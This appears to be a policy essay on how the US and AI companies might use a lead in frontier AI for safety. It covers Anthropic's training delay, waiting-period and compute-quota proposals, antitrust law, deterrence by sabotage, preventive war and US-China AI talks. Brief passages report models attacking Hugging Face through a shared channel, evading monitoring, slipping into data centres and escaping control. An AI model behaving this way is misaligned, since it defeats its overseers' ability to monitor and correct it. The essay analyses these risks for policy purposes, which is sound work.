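Anthropic has made the clearest attempt so far to use some of its own lead for safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was not prompted by a security incident. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

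A day later, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates this.

Starting one training run six weeks later delays AI from reaching a dangerous level by only two to three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, probably using some of the chips that pre-training would have occupied. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned. Anthropic mainly loses some weeks of having the new model, including its help with research, and makes up most of the remaining time.

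Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. He wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

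| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

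A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new AI model and keeps researchers from using the best one each time. It still falls far short of stopping research, because researchers can carry on with a model that is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not produce his extra year or two. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. All these figures also depend on how that model represents research that nobody has yet seen.

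If the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, it can hardly have given China much more than three days. The delay may also have improved safety by more than that figure suggests. A model can be stolen once it exists, so strengthening security beforehand is worthwhile even if the model then arrives almost on time.

One commenter under StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause was real, asking if Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would risk someone blowing the whistle. Outsiders cannot check this, but evaluators working inside Anthropic could, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

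### Rules for every American company

The AI Futures Project offers four ways for the US government to slow all its frontier companies at once, and thinks it could begin with almost no preparation:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce this is to make them use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- **Compute quotas.** Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
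- **An age limit.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors estimate how much danger each company is creating, and the government sets a maximum.

Much safety research also makes models more capable, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish it from capability research. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety quota. A company that secretly used the quota for capability research would have to share its discoveries with its competitors.

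The group's example of a risk cap is alarming. It starts from the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed that Gan's model also uses, and supposes that American rules could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That works out at a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

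1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40%

These inputs are guesses, and the AI Futures Project presents them as such. If we accept them, the US can use its lead to reduce the risk greatly, but not to a level that an engineer would call safe. American aviation rules, for example, allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, training it or using it internally. Lifland supports most of this but would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than make training depend on whether safeguards have kept up. Caps look like the better start, because an inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is trustworthy. But they are also clumsier, because a fixed quota creates much of its delay early on, when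 models are weaker and the extra time is less useful.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that he thought winning would help deal with the risks. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that he was soon describing the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China.

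In UnHerd, Leavy develops this objection. He thinks a country can win either by owning the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. If American developers must always be able to withdraw a model, they cannot publish its weights, and developing countries will build on Chinese models instead.

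Leavy is right that such a rule would not allow open weights. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their leading models closed, so Amodei's plan is not the reason Qwen is popular. A government could also exempt weaker models. Leavy's point about superintelligence is correct only if the United States slows down by more than its lead. A country that is seven months ahead and slows down by three months still reaches superintelligence first.

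*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply, in his November essay, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills, mostly aimed at tightening chip controls. This is a good answer if the delay lasts weeks or a few months, but not if it lasts two years.

Trump's belief that winning will take care of the risks is plausible if the danger is what China might do with powerful AI, but winning sooner doesn't help prevent American systems from escaping control.

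### Who should set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries are genuine but doesn't want AI companies to supervise themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can enforce the requirement with large fines. He expects evaluators at Anthropic to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. The evaluators would work beside people with the same skills and much higher pay, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking.

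Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed requiring them at every company. That answers part of the objection. But even with a legal right of access, evaluators may not be independent if they hope the companies will hire them later. Karpf also complains that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic. A government could pay the evaluators itself and bar them from joining the companies for some years afterwards. Until it does something like this, evaluators are better than no outside check, but they cannot stop a company that has decided to go faster.

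### The nearest competitor is American

A company that slows down alone will usually lose its place to another American company long before China catches up. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next one and seven months ahead of China. If the leader stops for six months, the second company catches up after two months and keeps going, so the first company restarts four months behind. The American frontier has stood still for only two months, which cuts the US lead over China to five months, and a possibly less careful developer is now in front.

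RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's position of asking everyone to slow down but not stopping alone with this argument. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then makes disaster more likely. The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it, so if three companies each believe they are the safest, none of them will stop.

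Amodei concedes that staying in front speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz thinks setting an example does not justify this while Anthropic's own standards are still inadequate. But Anthropic does influence other companies. Amodei says that when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This could spread a practice that requires little of a company. A company is much less likely to copy a six-month pause, because the longer its competitor waits, the more it gains by carrying on.

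### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it risky for American companies to agree to slow down together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists what companies might do jointly, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling compute and pausing if a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause looks most like a traditional antitrust offence, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, courts usually treat a plain agreement of that kind as illegal without asking whether it did any good.

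A safety motive may not protect the companies in court. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members to protect the public from unsafe work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could argue that a pause concerns research and not sales, or that an uncontrolled AI is a different kind of danger from a badly designed bridge. But few company lawyers would want to test these arguments, and as Felstead says, the fear of a case can deter cooperation even if the companies would win.

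Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law allows. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead suggests new guidance, or a law that protects approved safety work the way existing laws protect some joint research. Either would make it easier to share test results and incident reports.

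Antitrust law does not prevent a mandatory slowdown. If Congress required a 60-day wait or capped research compute, companies could comply without agreeing on anything with their competitors. A company can also pause on its own, as Anthropic did. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle only to a voluntary agreement between companies. They could make such an agreement quickly, while legislation may take longer than the lead lasts.

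### Would the leader ever choose to stop?

A lead allows the leader to slow down but doesn't give it a reason to. Unlike the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, real leaders have uses for a lead besides safety. Karpf observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and the company's shares began trading in November. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists learned that there was no German bomb to race against.

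The case for saving the lead until late makes this problem worse. At every stage, a company can say that the next models will be more useful for safety research, or that its lead is still too short to risk, and both may be true each time. If it always waits for a better moment, it will reach superintelligence without having used its lead for safety.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That leaves the judgement to the people with the most to lose from stopping. IFP's thresholds are more promising, because a company or government would choose them before knowing whose model would cross them. They need to be specific enough that no one can argue them away at the last moment. For example, a rule might require a developer whose model evades monitoring in a test to stop using it for AI research until outside evaluators have confirmed a fix.

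Lifland wants to reverse the usual order, with the United States pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then trying hard for an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This at least guarantees that some of the lead is used for caution. But it uses up months of the lead when models are less dangerous, leaving fewer for later if the talks failed.

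### What would the time buy?

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how more capable models behave. Current models do misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can now study that misbehaviour directly.

Some safety work has a fairly clear end. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed only after the models had attacked Hugging Face. A company can find and close such channels, improve its monitoring and rehearse what to do if a model tries to get into its data centre unobserved. Six months would help with these jobs, and would also give network operators time to repair weaknesses that the newest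 models can find.

Alignment is much less predictable. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Nobody knows how long alignment will take to solve, so neither can prove the other wrong. But if Lifland is right, no plausible American lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time.

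AI might increase the amount of safety research that can be done in each month of a lead. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But the models had a score to improve, which many of the hardest questions in alignment lack, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it believes it can misbehave without being caught. Companies would also be relying on models they don't fully trust to help make the next ones trustworthy.

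The best first use of a lead of several months is probably to secure model weights. Companies know roughly how to do this and can finish much of the work in that time, and it helps preserve the lead that makes other safety work possible. One successful theft could reduce the United States' lead by more than a six-month pause would.

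## How might a rival respond to being left behind?

If the United States used its months of lead time to make AI safer, China would meanwhile be wondering what the United States intended to do with that AI. China has mostly responded to American advantages in technology by copying the technology, finding other suppliers and restricting exports that Americans need. An attack on American AI facilities looks unlikely today, but it would become more likely if Chinese leaders came to believe that American superintelligence would leave China unable to defend itself.

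### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The best-known account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but that states have few such harmless options. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast, trade or colonies.

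Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that Britain could seize. But the British were right that Germany had built its fleet to use against them, which shows that a state's fear of its rival can be well founded.

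An AI lead large enough to reassure Washington may make Beijing fear that it will soon be unable to defend itself. American developers used Claude Mythos Preview to repair the Firefox browser, and China's minister of state security described the same model as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. Both the use and the warning were reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defence is easier than attack and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nobody can tell by looking at a general-purpose model whether it will be used for defence or attack.

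In his view, the strongest cause of the dilemma is fear of what happens to a state that cooperates while its rival cheats. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait to see whether a foreign disturbance became dangerous. Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to interfere early. Americans had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive the Soviet Union getting the bomb first, while supporters thought that would almost certainly be catastrophic.

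China can probably tolerate coming second in AI as long as its nuclear weapons could survive an attack. If its generals thought AI would soon find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, China would be in Austria's position.

Fear can also narrow the choices officials consider. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

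### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that if each side could sabotage the other's project, neither would dare to bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

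The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival finishes its AI project, rather than retaliating after an attack. That state would begin with espionage and warnings, move on to covert cyber operations that spoil training runs, and physically attack data centres only if those failed. The leader, expecting to lose its project anyway, would slow down or negotiate.

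Deterrence by threat of sabotage is stable only if each country can see roughly what the other is building, and both know which projects would provoke sabotage and how the responses would escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both countries to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to avoid making the data centres invulnerable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, identifies the clearest red line as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors entirely by themselves rather than helping people do it.

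Using a lead to secure model weights could make an attack on the leader's data centres more likely. One defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical article, described stealing weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. A follower that can steal the leader's best model has less reason to attack the building it runs in, so better security would take away one of China's milder options. Weights are still worth securing, because thieves could include criminals and other governments, and a thief can remove any safeguards from a stolen model. The concern about provoking an attack is a better argument against putting data centres underground, which would protect them from attack but do little against theft.

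### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

To deter a rival's AI project, a state must be able to observe it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. A state may need to watch dozens of sites, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, and spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods. The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly argues that rivals may fail to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

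Mistakes could be dangerous in both directions. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. Even good intelligence would produce many such errors if real cases were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an American company is secretly running fully automated research, and that Chinese spies would detect it 90% of the time but would report it wrongly 10% of the time. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

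(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two in three alarms would be false. Arnold fears that each side would feel pressure to strike first, knowing the other might strike on such evidence.

Red lines are hard to draw even when everyone can see what is happening. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as basic requirements of deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Recent experience supports them. Claude has been doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, and it is hard to say at what percentage China should act.

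Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone already agrees that attacking a power grid is hostile, whereas companies in both countries train AI models openly and sell access to them. A government could therefore cross a vague red line without realising that it had done anything provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect attitudes to AI to change as officials understand the stakes.

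Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive about whether sabotage would work. Critics say a determined country could disperse its computing or move it underground. The two reply that large data centres are expensive, hot and hard to bury, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. The threat of sabotage would therefore slow a project even if nobody carried it out. Their argument probably holds for fully automated research, which needs huge numbers of chips, but less well for a single training run, which may need only a small share of a country's chips.

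The threat may also not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and suggest that Washington could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

A country with a weak AI industry might act before a rival crosses a red line. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, but a doctrine that presents sabotage as legitimate self-defence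 could also encourage the most frightened governments to use it.

One of the critics has since tried to put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. His figures imply these outcomes:

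| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The 17% matters at least as much as the 25% Delaney emphasises, because it includes the paths to a major war. On these figures, sabotage leads to a confrontation two times in five, though his estimates are guesses and a threat could also work without China carrying it out.

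### The argument for preventive war

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, argue that a country that races to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Their argument about war draws on a long tradition, going back to Thucydides, that treats shifts in power as a cause of conflict. A state that expects to be much weaker tomorrow has a reason to fight today. For China to attack American AI on these grounds, four things would have to be true:

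1. Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage.
2. They see it coming in time to act.
3. They think an attack would stop it or delay it for long.
4. They would rather risk nuclear war than accept the American advantage.

The advantage may be an illusion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the strategic balance more stable. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. The risk of preventive war therefore depends more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right.

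*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push a state into a preventive attack. Import AI summarised its conclusion as yes, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Similarly, in the crisis exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a special advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, though carrying it out would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

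Rendall and colleagues doubt that most policymakers hold such beliefs yet, since superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to them. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. History mostly supports them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated against the United States with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. As a counterexample, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. Data centres have also been attacked before. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain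 in March 2026.

A simple calculation shows how these conditions combine. Attacking is worthwhile for the follower if:

belief × effectiveness × loss from domination > chance of war × loss from war

Here belief is the follower's estimate of the chance that it will be dominated if it does nothing, and effectiveness is the chance that an attack would prevent this. Suppose the follower rates the harm from domination at 100 and from war at 200. If a missile strike had a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of starting a war, the follower would strike only if it put the chance of domination above 40%. If covert sabotage had a 20% chance of working and a 1% chance of starting a war, the follower would attempt it if it put the chance of domination above 10%.

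These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sabotage would probably come long before missiles. In this example, the leader could raise the threshold for a missile strike from 40% to 80% by convincing its rival that coming second would mean a loss of only 50.

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Both countries might overestimate their own strength, because AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal. A crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, would be more dangerous if either side thought the balance of power was about to shift. A government that was falling behind might automate more of its nuclear decisions to make sure it could retaliate, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

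Rendall and colleagues observe that scepticism about superintelligence lowers the risk of preventive war but leads governments to neglect the risk of losing control. Persuading Chinese leaders that superintelligence could escape human control may therefore also persuade them that an American project is worth stopping. Anyone who gives that warning also needs to offer a way to slow down.

### The Manhattan Trap

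*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. A country might race because it assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if both assumptions are true, its rival will see the race as a threat to its survival and may go to war to stop it. The paper also argues that racing would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy, since whoever controlled such a system could use it against fellow citizens.

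The two papers list slightly different dangers. Rendall and colleagues include the possibility that the United States would lose, while Katzke and Futerman give more weight to what winning might do to American democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman address people who already accept the case for racing, so they don't have to show that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues try to assess what governments actually believe, which makes their conclusion about war more tentative.

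That hesitation exposes a gap in *The Manhattan Trap*, whose argument works if both countries make the same assumptions. An American official could accept that superintelligence would be decisive, judge that Beijing does not think so, and hope to finish before it changes its mind. That position would be consistent, but it would be an enormous gamble, because China can also read American essays about dominance.

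Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, similar to the stag hunt, and conclude that cooperation is achievable. But it would depend on both governments taking the danger seriously enough, and there is little evidence that Beijing does.

### Does a clear lead bring a rival to the table?

Some supporters of a large American lead expect the opposite reaction. If China had no realistic chance of catching up, it might stop trying and accept the best terms it could get. Anthropic believes safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has such a lead, and Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable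 consequences.

The early nuclear age is the closest precedent, and it gives little support to the hope that a rival will accept limits once it has fallen behind. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered to give them up once a system of international control was working, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear forces. A year later Khrushchev was secretly installing missiles in Cuba, partly, most historians think, to make up for that weakness. The two countries signed their first major agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

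The best counterexample came in the 1980s. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks. It returned in 1985, and a 1987 treaty abolished that whole class of missile. Pressure probably helped, but so did a new Soviet leader and the United States' willingness to scrap its own missiles in return. A lead in AI could bring China into negotiations in the same way if the Americans offered to give up some of that lead, though Trump's talk of winning makes such an offer hard to believe.

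A few nuclear cases suggest that a losing rival is more likely to work harder or gamble than to give in, at least at first, but they cannot settle what China would do about AI.

### How has China responded so far?

China's past conduct is better evidence of how it might respond than American theories are. In December 2024, the day after Washington extended its chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. In October 2025 it announced sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors, then suspended most of the restrictions after Trump and Xi met and Washington suspended a rule of its own. This kind of pressure is easy for China to reverse and carries little risk of war. Chinese companies have also smuggled and rented chips, and allegedly distilled American models.

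China has reacted differently to threats to its nuclear deterrent. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook from 2013, warns that American missile defences and fast conventional weapons could weaken China's ability to retaliate, and discusses launching nuclear missiles while an enemy's are still in flight. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile has since grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. The book predates the current argument about superintelligence, and China has other reasons to want more warheads. Still, it suggests that if Chinese officers came to see AI as a threat to their missiles, China would build more of them and plan to fire them sooner.

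There is much less evidence that China is considering attacks on American AI projects. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that Americans have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Chinese companies have since begun to announce such ambitions themselves, but the judgement still seems fair for the government. On the American side, at least one analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first, and Chinese planners have presumably noticed.

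A wider American lead would most likely prompt China to spend more on domestic chips, steal more technology and apply more pressure over minerals. Covert sabotage is less likely but plausible. Open attack is a remote possibility, and would depend on Chinese leaders changing their minds about superintelligence. One sign of such a change would be Chinese military writers starting to describe American AI research as a danger to China's nuclear forces rather than its computer networks.

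Washington can make that change less likely without giving up its lead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify a war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, so that a country could survive a rival's sudden breakthrough without having to strike first. The most useful assurance would be a US promise not to use AI to hunt for China's nuclear missiles. Beijing would have trouble checking it, and a future president could break it.

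Sharing safety methods requires less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a bomb. Rendall and colleagues recommend doing the same with solutions to misalignment. American companies would have to make sure that a method did not also make Chinese models more capable. This is often difficult, but some methods, such as tests for whether a model evades monitoring, would reveal little.

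## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military actions that use AI. Neither government has promised to slow AI development or publicly explained how the warning channel will work.

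### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI at their summit in San Francisco in November 2023. An analysis from Fudan University traces the current dialogue to that summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but signed nothing. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Tarun Chhabra, one of the delegation's two heads, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic.

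According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while the Chinese delegation treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions.

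In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

### Beijing, May 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations for Trump's visit to Beijing. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* summarises a newspaper report that he was waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart, although Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had already joined discussions about a channel for talks. One proposed subject was the misuse of powerful open-source tools by people outside government.

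After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Guo gave no date or agenda. He said the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, which is a broader aim than reducing risk.

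Analysts disagreed about why China had agreed. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Beijing mainly wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had made AI a more practical part of talks between the two countries, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Both could be right, since a government can want calmer trade relations and also worry about AI accidents.

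### Washington, September 2026

The first exchange took place during the eighth round of trade talks, shortly before Xi arrived in Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the two sides' "first dialogue on AI" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry presumably meant the first in the new series, since the two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva.

At the summit, the governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another exchange, and create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. They differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

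The more obvious difference is the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said that both countries had agreed to use his term. The Chinese list of results calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't mention an agreement on the name. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the two governments are negotiating over machines far more capable than people.

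China's list, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes a promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum might matter more than the AI channel if an incident involved ships or missiles.

American officials played down the results. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail. China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

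Trump's reluctance extends to international rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In Washington, by contrast, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Xi didn't propose a limit on what Chinese companies may build, so the two leaders differ mainly in rhetoric.

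### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has since announced that this exchange took place.

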